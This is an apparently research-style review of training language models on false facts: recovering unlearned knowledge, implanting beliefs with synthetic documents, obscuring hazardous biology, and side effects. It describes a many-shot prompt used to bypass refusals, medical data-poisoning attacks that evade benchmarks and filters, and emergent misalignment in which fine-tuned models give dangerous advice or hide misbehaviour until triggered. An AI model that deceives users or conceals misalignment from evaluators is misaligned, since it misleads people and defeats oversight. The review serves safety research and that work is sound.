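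Another difficulty with the false-statement method is that its sentences cover every wrong option and never the right one, so they reveal the held-out facts by elimination. A model might have lost the original facts, then learned during retraining to choose the option that the false sentences left out. The recovered accuracy would then have come from the false statements rather than from knowledge the model had kept.

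The researchers' fourth dataset makes it unlikely that retraining taught the model to choose the missing option. They fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people, then tried to remove that knowledge. After training on the wrong years, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model answered almost perfectly, so little knowledge of the birth years seems to have survived. If the model had learned to choose the missing option, that strategy should have worked here too.

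Deeb and Roger corrected the birthday result after a reviewer asked about duplicates in the dataset. In an earlier version, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the removed information. After they fixed the dataset, the recovery largely disappeared for two of the three methods but remained high for RMU. To check that the invented birthdays were independent, they also retrained a model that had never learned any of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, not far above chance.

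The test can recover suppressed birthdays, so the low recovery rate had another cause. In a separate experiment, Deeb and Roger trained the birthdays into the first half of the model's layers and then trained only the second half to suppress them, so the facts had to remain in the weights. Suppression lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

Training on false statements appears to have erased facts that the model had recently learned through fine-tuning, but to have mostly hidden those it learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. They had only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and they tested a simple form of training on false statements. Roger has suggested more careful alternatives.

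Retraining can restore suppressed knowledge even when the training data is about something else. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can bring back abilities that unlearning had suppressed, as can putting filler text before the question. It also cites earlier work in which training on a few unrelated examples almost completely reversed unlearning. The training data in these cases did not teach the model the answers it later gave.

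### How much a filtered model could have stored

Unlearned models first learn the facts and are then trained not to use them. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed most of the relevant documents before training the model in the biology experiment, so elicitation can explain its higher scores only if it learned some of the answers anyway.

The model may have learned a few facts from documents that the filter missed or from general biology texts. But a lot of hidden knowledge would probably have shown up on the cloze test, where the model stayed near chance even when the researchers optimized its internal activity to draw out answers. A better method might have found more, so this result is not proof.

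The filtered model is also less likely to have had knowledge that was missing from its answers, because annealing had already trained it extensively to answer questions. Elicitation therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the rise, and domain familiarity remains the better explanation.

A version of Deeb and Roger's design could test this. Researchers could train a filtered model and an unfiltered one on false versions of only half the papers, then test both on the other half, using the questions that Claude wrote from individual abstracts. If the false papers mainly bring out stored knowledge, the unfiltered model should gain more on the held-out questions, since it has more of that knowledge. If they mainly supply missing vocabulary, the filtered model should gain more. If true statements left in the false papers are responsible, the gains should be largest on questions from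 the papers that Claude rewrote.

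## How well false facts replace true ones

Training on Deeb and Roger's false sentences changed a model's answers but left most of the facts it had learned in pretraining in its weights. Other researchers have implanted false claims much more firmly by training models on thousands of documents consistent with each claim, but it is less clear that this removes the true facts.

### Building a world around a false claim

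The usual method is synthetic document training, also called synthetic document fine-tuning or SDF. One model writes documents that convey a chosen claim, and another model trains on them. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the version that researchers at Anthropic use. To convince a model that a frog's heart has four chambers, they would proceed as follows:

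1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. It might say that a complete wall divides the frog's ventricle in two and keeps oxygen-rich blood apart from the rest.
2. Summarise this description as a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, have a language model think of kinds of document that might mention it, such as dissection guides and pet-care columns, and then of specific documents of each kind.
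4. Have the model write several versions of each document, then criticise and revise them to make them more realistic and consistent.
5. Fine-tune the target model on the results as if they were additional pretraining text.

The universe context is a shared description meant to keep the documents consistent about a false fact's consequences. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a world in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. In that world, either the Earth's year has a different length or something else keeps it the same, and documents written without a shared description could easily disagree about which.

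In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on 40,000 documents. They count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. Their tests include multiple-choice questions and open questions whose answers a second model grades. In the strictest test, they describe the true and false worlds to the model and ask which is more likely to be real.

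### What makes a false claim take hold

How well a false fact replaces a true one depends mostly on how plausible it is. Wang and colleagues trained models on false news events dated after the models' original training data ended, false events from before then, and claims that contradict basic knowledge. The models came to believe many of them, but belief on the strictest test fell steadily across the three groups. One model used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve a physics problem, but recognised that the law was false when it saw the true and false versions side by side.

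Slocum and colleagues tried to predict which false claims a model would come to believe. Before training the model on these claims, they measured how much probability it gave to the false option when a question offered it alongside the true one. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in later belief between claims on most of their tests. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted belief less well.

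By this measure, a filtered model should be easy to mislead, because it starts with little knowledge for the false documents to overcome.

Training also has to include many false documents. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents about a single claim. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, and belief in the least plausible claims kept rising with more. For plausible claims, the researchers could use far fewer documents and repeat them, keeping the total amount of training the same. This worked less well for implausible claims. Belief in one of them was 80% with 40,000 different documents but 50% with 2,000 repeated ones.

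Training on many kinds of document mainly helps a model apply a claim beyond direct questions about it. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model only on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context, it answered direct questions almost as well as a model trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. It might answer that a frog's heart has four chambers and still describe oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood mixing in a single ventricle.

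Larger and more capable models have not been harder to mislead so far. Wang and colleagues tested the least plausible claims on three Claude models of increasing capability, and belief in the claims stayed roughly constant. In a set of models that differed only in size, belief stayed flat or rose with size. However, the most capable Claude model tested was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Wang and colleagues warn that more advanced models might recover the truth through introspection or by knowing about the technique.

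### Overwriting hazardous knowledge

Wang and colleagues also tried the method as a safeguard. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false information about four hazardous topics, then used a prompt containing 400 examples of compliance to get past its refusals. The model almost always gave the false information instead of what it had learned in pretraining. Its general capabilities stayed about the same, including its score on college chemistry questions.

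This is a better result than O'Brien and colleagues got with false biology documents, but the test was easier in two ways. First, Wang and colleagues measured whether the model repeated the falsehoods they had written, while O'Brien and colleagues used an existing benchmark that was not written around theirs. Second, the attack was only a prompt, while an attacker with the weights could retrain the model on some correct facts and see whether others came back, as Deeb and Roger did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many unlearning methods fail under further fine-tuning and propose, as a stricter evaluation, training a model to separate its true beliefs from the implanted ones.

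### How deep the belief goes

A model can repeat a claim without treating it like the rest of its knowledge. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted claim resembles knowledge from pretraining. They measure it by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives scrutiny, and whether the model's internal activity represents it as true.

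Researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared synthetic document training with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model links a subject to a different object, such as "cake" to 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit handles only one short statement at a time, so they split the universe context into single sentences and edited each one.

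Both prompting and synthetic documents changed the models' reasoning on related questions. Models that had learned the wrong baking temperature used it when writing software for an oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Weight editing often changed one aspect or consequence of a claim without changing the others.

The researchers challenged the models in three ways. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the false claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often gave up the false claim, while those trained on synthetic documents kept most of their false beliefs and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. The models trained on documents gave up claims much more often when the claims contradicted basic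 knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues tried four ways of making a model reason for longer, and none consistently reduced its belief in implanted false claims either. They implanted six such claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case it wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F, so it could evidently still produce the true answer, at least as something other people say.

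To measure belief internally, the researchers trained a probe on statements of ordinary knowledge and then applied it to the implanted claims. For both prompting and synthetic documents, the probe classified most false claims as true and their correct counterparts as false. The least plausible claims were again an exception. But prompting passed this test and then failed under challenge, so passing it is weak evidence that a belief will last.

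A stricter probe gave a less favourable result. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, then included 20 facts they had not implanted to make a set of 60. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of these and tested it on the one left out. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false events from after the training data ended and three of the five from shortly before. False claims were hardest to detect where the model had little or no contrary information to begin with.

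A probe may detect a false claim through something other than the model's disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up traces of this. Partly to control for such clues, they also implanted true facts by the same method and included them in the probe's training. When they left these true facts out, the probe detected more of the false claims.

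Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for disbelief in another way. They translated activity in a model's middle layers into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while the model was answering. These words appeared often in the original model when the prompt contained a false claim. In a model trained on synthetic documents about a claim, they were rare for that claim but still appeared for other false claims. The training had apparently changed how the model processed that one claim without disabling its general reaction to falsehood.

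They mainly wanted to get the benefits of synthetic documents without training a new model for every claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact before it in a marked section of the prompt. When they put a new false fact in that section, the model often treated it as its own knowledge. On simple questions, it did so 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. It was still more likely to give up the false fact when challenged than a model trained on documents about that claim. The model had learned to accept whatever appeared in one part of the prompt, and that skill seems easier to abandon than a belief built from thousands of documents.

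### Whether warnings would help

Adding a warning to false documents that their claims are wrong may not teach a model the truth, or even keep it from learning the falsehood. Next-token training on the sentence "It is a myth that a frog's heart has four chambers" still makes "four" more probable after "a frog's heart has". The model has to learn separately that "It is a myth that" reverses the meaning, and the sentence never gives the correct number, three.

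Slocum and colleagues tested a weaker kind of signal, the apparent credibility of the source. They revised their documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The choice of source made no real difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so credibility may not have been the reason. They mention earlier work in which models learned to favour sources that looked reliable.

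Telling the model after training that it had just learned something false only slightly reduced its belief in most of the implanted claims. This suggests that a warning cannot be relied on to undo the effect of repeating a claim, but it does not show what would happen if every training document stated that its claim was false.

Even a perfectly effective label would only rule out one answer, which is little help when there are many possible ones.

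### Recovering the original facts

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can recover its original knowledge after training on false facts. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, and Llama 3 8B got 65.8% of them right. They had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each containing five plausible but false facts about one person, such as the wrong birthplace. Each false fact appeared about 60 times. Some versions of the passages also contained true facts about unrelated subjects, such as countries.

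After training the model on these passages, the researchers tried to undo the effect with three unlearning methods. The methods used the false passages and some ordinary web text, but none of the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of the original facts that the model got right.

| Unrelated true facts per passage | After false training | Gradient ascent | KL divergence | Negative preference optimization |
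|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 1 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 45.2 | 64.9 |
| 3 | 50.4 | 34.9 | 47.5 | 64.0 |
| 5 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 |

Negative preference optimization restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, while gradient ascent made matters worse. Both reduce the probability of the false text, but gradient ascent keeps pushing however improbable the text has become. Negative preference optimization instead minimises a penalty for each token that is proportional to

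log(1 + *r*^β)

Here *r* is the token's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning began, and β is a positive constant. With β set to 1, the penalty starts at 0.69, falls to 0.10 when the token is a tenth as probable as before, and is close to zero when it is a hundredth as probable. The penalty therefore fades once the model has mostly stopped producing the false text, which probably explains why the method does less damage to everything else.

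For the version with four unrelated facts per passage, the researchers also looked at individual facts that the original model knew and the falsely trained model got wrong. Negative preference optimization restored 73% of them. For another 20%, the model dropped the false answer but gave a different wrong one, and for 6% it kept the false answer.

The correct answers must have come mostly from the model's weights, because rejecting a false birthplace reveals very little about the true one. Guessing could more easily explain correct answers about a person's citizenship or language, where a name narrows the possibilities, and those were among the facts that the method restored most reliably. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this reliability to how well the original model knew those facts, since recovery was more common for the kinds of fact it had answered most accurately.

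Training on the false passages also lowered accuracy on the same kinds of question about people the passages did not target. So it had partly disrupted how the model answered questions about birthplaces in general, and much of the damage may have been of this kind rather than to individual facts. Reversing that disruption would bring back many answers at once. Deeb and Roger's results have a similar explanation.

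Rezaei and colleagues also found a kind of false text whose effects they could not undo. They replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, so that every "John" might become "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on those five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and none of the three methods raised it above 32.4%. The model may have lost the facts, or it may have kept them and the methods failed to recover them. Retraining it on correct facts about some of the five people and testing it on the others would help to show which.

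### Making the truth impossible to pick out

Roger has proposed a different aim for false training, which is to make a model unable to distinguish true facts about a subject from fake ones. Training the model on documents that developers have altered carefully enough should have this effect. He argues that such a model would be almost as bad for someone seeking facts about the subject as a model that had learned none.

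Suppose a model's weights hold both "three" and "four" as the number of chambers in a frog's heart, with nothing to show which is correct. Anyone who extracts both answers still has to guess. If fully describing the frog's circulation requires ten such facts, each with one false alternative, a guesser would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. Roger notes that people could defeat the scheme by checking the answers against outside sources or sharing lists of the false facts.

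He also suggests a test of whether such training has worked. In outline:

1. Teach the model 100 false facts.
2. Train it to tell true from false using 50 of them.
3. Test whether it can tell true from false on the other 50.

The facts have to be independent of one another, as in Deeb and Roger's test. If a model chose at random between the true and false versions of the last 50 facts, it would get between 36% and 64% right in about 95% of cases. A score of 90% would be clear evidence that its weights still contained information about which versions were true.

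Passing this test would matter more than changing the model's answers, because an answer shows only what the model says by default. The model may say "four" in every conversation while its weights still encode "three" as the better-supported answer. The second step of Roger's test directly rewards the model for using any such difference, and he considers this kind of training a very efficient way to make a model try. The step also resembles a realistic attack, in which someone with a textbook could look up 50 of the altered facts, train the model on them, and use it to identify the truth about facts they could not look up.

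A model could fail the test without remembering the truth, because it might have learned to recognise traces of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent expressions of surprise. That could be nearly as useful to an attacker if the true answer is also in the weights. If it is not, the attacker can only rule out "four". Implanting some true facts by the same method, as Slocum and colleagues did for their stricter probe, would help to show whether the model remembered the truth or recognised the traces.

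A model could also pass the test only because training on false facts had damaged its ability to judge claims in general. Sutradhar and Roger found that training on synthetic documents about single claims reduced a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. The test therefore needs ordinary true and false statements as a control.

The closest published result to Roger's test comes from Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe, which is also trained on some facts and tested on another. Most of their false claims would have failed by that standard. The claims that the probe didn't detect might still fail Roger's test, because a simple probe uses activity from one layer, while fine-tuning can use the whole model. Roger expected the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments to fail his test too.

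### Coherent and piecemeal falsification

Evidence from synthetic document training supports O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that rewriting each biology paper separately was a mistake. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that were sometimes vague or inconsistent with the universe context, then had Claude revise them with different priorities. Making the documents more consistent and more direct about the claim greatly increased the model's belief in it, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

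An error in the earlier study supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues had reported that the revision step substantially strengthened belief. They later discovered that they had not given the universe context to the model writing the first drafts, so those drafts sometimes contradicted it. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly, which suggests that much of its apparent benefit had come from restoring consistency. AlphaEdit, which was given separate one-sentence edits, also failed to produce integrated beliefs, but this is weaker evidence because AlphaEdit differs from document training in many other ways.

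The biology documents may have lacked repetition even more than coherence. Slocum and colleagues needed one to five million tokens to implant each claim, so if the biology documents came to about 150 million tokens, they could have implanted 30 to 150 claims. But they spread their changes over 24,453 papers, so a false detail from a single paper might have appeared only a few times. *RESTOR* shows that about 60 appearances can do considerable damage, so disrupting existing knowledge may not take thousands of documents per claim, though it probably takes more than a few appearances.

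Conflict with the model's existing knowledge is a less likely reason for the failure. The strongly filtered model had little true knowledge of the subject, and synthetic documents have worked best when there is little such knowledge to contradict them. True statements left in the rewritten papers may not have weakened the false training either. In *RESTOR*, adding true but unrelated facts to the false passages made the false training more effective, perhaps because the passages became longer and more varied.

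A coherent version of the biology experiment looks affordable. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000 documents. At that rate, 10,000 documents on each of 868 false claims, one for every question in the multiple-choice test, would cost around $17,000. At 500 tokens each, the documents would make up about 9% of the 50 billion annealing tokens. It is unclear whether training could implant so many false claims at once, because the largest such experiment by Slocum and colleagues implanted only 40 facts, half of them true.

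If developers only want to make the truth unavailable, consistent false facts may also be the wrong goal. The substituted names in *RESTOR* formed no consistent picture of anyone, yet their effects were the hardest to reverse. In the biology experiment, though, filtering had already kept out most of the facts that inconsistent false ones could have obscured.

Coherent documents could still raise test scores by making the model more familiar with the domain, as the piecemeal ones may have done. A better measure of success would be how much longer an attacker needed to teach the model the correct answers.

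## Unintended effects of training on false facts

Training on false facts can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. It can also make a model's written answers worse without lowering its multiple-choice scores much. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models only with multiple-choice and cloze questions, so they could have missed either effect.

### From wrong answers to broad misbehaviour

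Emergent misalignment is broad harmful or dishonest behaviour that appears after training on a narrow dataset. Betley and colleagues first reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code.

Turner and colleagues (2025) got similar results by training models on bad medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, reports that Turner's group found that 40% of answers were misaligned in models with as few as 14 billion weights, while 99% remained coherent. But bad medical advice is harmful as well as false, so the falsehood alone may not have caused the misalignment.

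Wrong answers about harmless subjects are a better test. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found that training on invalid solutions to math problems made models score higher on a measure of "evil" character. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used a trivia dataset called Obvious Lies, which pairs 6,000 questions with confident and clearly wrong answers. Every training example included an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully.

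When that instruction was present, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to non-trivia questions. It did so 11.6% of the time after training on wrong answers it had written itself, and 21.6% of the time after training on another model's. In the first case, the misalignment disappeared when the researchers replaced the instruction with a similarly worded harmless one.

### Five grades of wrongness

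Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether the amount of misalignment depends on how wrong the answers are. They had Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers to questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them three times to make them more wrong. A second model rated each answer's wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five grades by rating. In an example from a smaller model, the mildest wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

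The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each grade of wrong answers, leaving out the instruction to answer wrongly. They asked each copy two sets of unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment. After training on wrong mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% for the mildest grade to over 60% for the most extreme. The other subjects showed the same trend. General knowledge scores fell somewhat after training on trivia but otherwise mostly held steady.

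Before fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how much probability the model gave to each grade of wrong answer in a multiple-choice question. The less probability it gave to a grade, the more misaligned it became after training on answers of that grade. This correlation was stronger than 0.8 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) in every subject on one set of questions and stronger than 0.7 on the other.

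The fine-tuned models' answers to new questions in the same subject were about as wrong as the answers in their training data. But when the researchers offered the true answer alongside wrong ones, the models still gave the true answer more probability. A comparable model might write that a frog's heart has 40 chambers and still choose "three" on a multiple-choice test, so its test score would be a poor guide to the answers its users receive.

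### One false fact at a time

Developers are unlikely to train a model on thousands of absurd answers, but they do update individual facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore also studied the effect of changing one fact at a time. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 for which the model clearly favoured the truth, including the result of the Brexit referendum and facts about Pluto and mitochondria. The other eight all concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had no true belief to contradict.

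For each fact, the researchers had a model write two sets of false answers. For the "instructed" set, they told it to give wrong answers based on a false claim and never admit that the claim was false. For the "immersive" set, they described a world in which the claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the model being trained saw only questions and answers. A third set, with true answers, served as a control.

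They then used a probe to measure how far the truth still outranked the false claim:

surviving belief = (average probe score of true statements − average probe score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

Surviving belief is positive when the probe still rates the true version of a fact above the false one, and negative when it rates the false version higher. Among models trained on instructed answers, misalignment rose with surviving belief (the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other). After immersive training, surviving belief was negative for most facts.

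Immersive answers also caused less misalignment. This was true for all 12 facts on Betley and colleagues' questions and for 11 on the UK AI Security Institute's questions, where the two versions of the mitochondria fact caused equal misalignment. The difference varied in size and was close to zero for three of the facts.

Content filters did not flag this. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and a GPT-4o judge evaluated both kinds of false answer for seven of the facts, as well as good and bad advice for comparison.

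| Training data | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (most-flagged set) | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |

The filters screen for harmful content, which a false statement about Pluto does not contain. The researchers also tried persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. These distinguished false answers from true ones but did little to predict which false answers would cause more misalignment. Only sycophancy was consistently higher in the instructed sets, and the researchers suspect this reflects the compliant tone of their instructions.

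### What the correlations can show

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose that a model becomes misaligned when training makes it assert things it does not believe. In their view, this training teaches the model to lie, and the lying carries over to other subjects. They suggest that immersive answers do less harm because the model comes to believe them.

The correlation between facts supports this modestly. With only 12 facts, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The facts also differ in many ways besides how much the model believes them. A false claim that the model firmly rejects may be one that only a joker or a liar would make, and training on text typical of such people could cause misalignment whatever the model believes.

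Comparing two versions of the same false fact is stronger evidence because it removes many of these differences. But the instructions also changed the wording of the answers. A classifier that only counted words could tell instructed answers from immersive ones with 89% accuracy, or about 60% on a fact it had not seen. The wording may therefore have affected both the model's belief and its behaviour. Surviving belief alone also does not predict the amount of misalignment, because immersive answers caused less misalignment than instructed ones at the same level of belief.

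The probe results from the two experiments are hard to reconcile. With single facts, models were most misaligned when the probe still clearly favoured the truth. With the five grades, misalignment rose as the training data became more wrong, even though the probe became worse at telling false answers from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe both patterns as internal inconsistency, since some sign of the truth remains alongside the false answers. Because this explanation fits either result, it is harder to test.

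A more direct test would change the model's belief and keep the training answers the same. Researchers could use synthetic documents to convince one copy of a model that a false claim is true, then fine-tune that copy and an unaltered one on the same answers asserting the claim. If training a model to assert claims it disbelieves causes misalignment, the unaltered copy should become more misaligned than the other.

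The explanation also predicts that a filtered model would be at less risk than an ordinary one, because the false facts would contradict fewer true beliefs. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test this. They fine-tuned only on questions and answers, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and left synthetic documents and midtraining to future work, so their results may not apply to false papers mixed into the annealing data.

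### Characters learned in pretraining

In the OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues instead propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious and sarcastic ones. They propose that training on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with those characters' other habits. Joshi and colleagues give a similar account of truthfulness, in which models represent what kind of writer produced a text.

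To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model starts out giving a 1% probability that it is imitating a deliberate liar. A liar would give a certain wrong answer 90% of the time, whether it is plausible or absurd. An honest writer would give it 30% of the time if it is plausible but 1% of the time if it is absurd. After one such answer, the probability that the model is imitating a liar rises to about 3% if the answer is plausible and 48% if it is absurd. So this explanation can also account for why more extreme wrong answers caused more misalignment.

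OpenAI's researchers broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into about 2.1 million features and searched for those that became more active after training on wrong answers. One of them, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. This is evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment and isn't merely correlated with it.

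*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a related experiment on a model with 14 billion weights. Blocking a small set of internal directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking the small set also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the result does not show that a model can learn that behaviour without becoming misaligned.

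However, misaligned models' descriptions of themselves don't always match their behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems.

The OpenAI study also conflicts with *Knowingly Wrong* on how much the degree of wrongness matters. It trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight domains, including mathematics and science, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This may be partly because its scoring counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of these. GPT-4o had also written the subtle errors on request, so it may have been able to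 recognise them as false as easily as the obvious ones.

The two explanations could both be right, since a character who lies asserts things it does not believe. They differ on whether the model's own knowledge matters. If only the character suggested by the text matters, false answers in a suspicious tone could misalign even a model that could not recognize them as false.

Rewarding a model for wrong answers can make it misaligned, as can training it to imitate them. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice, and it became misaligned. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers raised scores on mathematics tests, but those scores would not show whether a model had also become misaligned.

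### Damage that standard tests miss

Mixing wrong data with correct data reduces visible misalignment. In the OpenAI study, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25% of the health advice in its training data was wrong, but when it was trained on code, 75% had to be insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, a level at which the tests found no misalignment. Further training on correct data for 35 short steps removed nearly all of the misalignment caused by insecure code.

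Dubiński and colleagues found that such remedies can hide misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour had a similar but much smaller weakness, which appeared when the prompt resembled a coding task.

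The false biology papers would have been a far smaller share of the training data than the fish recipes, and they were documents rather than answers to users, so they may have caused no misalignment. But a researcher checking for misalignment would need to include questions that resemble the false papers, because general questions could fail to reveal it.

Small amounts of false text can also do more direct damage. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) added medical misinformation to The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and trained models on the result. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, harmful answers also became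 more common on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

Popular benchmarks did not reveal the damage, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where Eric Oermann's team did the work. The team caught 91.9% of the harmful content by checking the models' statements against a database of known medical relationships. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) found a similar result for fine-tuning. Its version of GPT-4o trained on poisoned medical data scored about as well on medical benchmarks as versions trained on clean data.

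One likely reason is that a benchmark asks about few of the claims that the false text changed. Another is that the biology models may have behaved like those in *Knowingly Wrong*, which wrote false answers but still favoured the true ones when they saw them as options. If so, O'Brien and colleagues could have measured steady or rising scores even though the models' written answers had become less accurate. If the false papers totalled 150 million tokens, as estimated earlier, they made up about 0.03% of all pretraining and annealing text, or 27 times the share in the vaccine experiment.

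### New facts can cause errors even when they are true

Some side effects of training on false facts may arise because the facts are new to the model rather than because they are false. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learning unfamiliar facts makes a model hallucinate, meaning state false things as if they were true, by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, an older Google model, on true facts.

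They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts across ten different prompts. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data and tested the model on other facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on the test fell as it learned them. They summarised the pattern as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

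Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and *U* is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. If half the training facts are unknown, the model's predicted accuracy is 40.6% when it has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. The predicted accuracy falls to 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too.

The harm was largest when every training fact was unknown to the model and the researchers kept training until it had learned them all. Accuracy on facts that the original model had always answered correctly was then 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when they stopped early. Removing the unknown facts also avoided most of the harm.

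Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because they thought a model might respond to them differently, so their results cannot show whether false facts are worse to train on than true ones. Almost any specialist biology is new to a model whose training data was heavily filtered, so training it on either the original papers or the rewritten ones could make it less reliable on what it already knows. An experiment on false documents therefore needs a control model trained on true documents that are equally unfamiliar.

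### Objections to deliberate falsehood, and replies

Even if training on false facts worked perfectly as a safeguard, it would have drawbacks. Roger, who has proposed using it to make dangerous knowledge impossible to pick out, acknowledges that ordinary users could receive information the developers had made up. The plausible biology rewrites changed the names of genes and proteins in college-level material, which students and doctors also use. Unlike a refusal, a confident false answer gives users no sign that they should look elsewhere.

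Developers could limit the harm by altering only a narrow range of dangerous facts and telling users which subjects are affected, without having to say which facts they changed. But Alber's results suggest that errors may spread to neighbouring subjects, so the warning might have to cover those too.

Another objection is that training on false facts is dishonest towards the model. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that it creates an adversarial relationship and could make models more paranoid and distressed. Pretraining text inevitably contains lies and mistakes, but he sees fine-tuning as closer to direct instruction, so he thinks deliberate falsehoods there break an implicit promise. Part of his objection applies even if models have no preferences. He considers honesty a virtue in developers, and notes that they may one day want to make agreements that require AI systems to trust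 them. Roger likewise notes that false training could make developers' promises to pay an AI system less credible.

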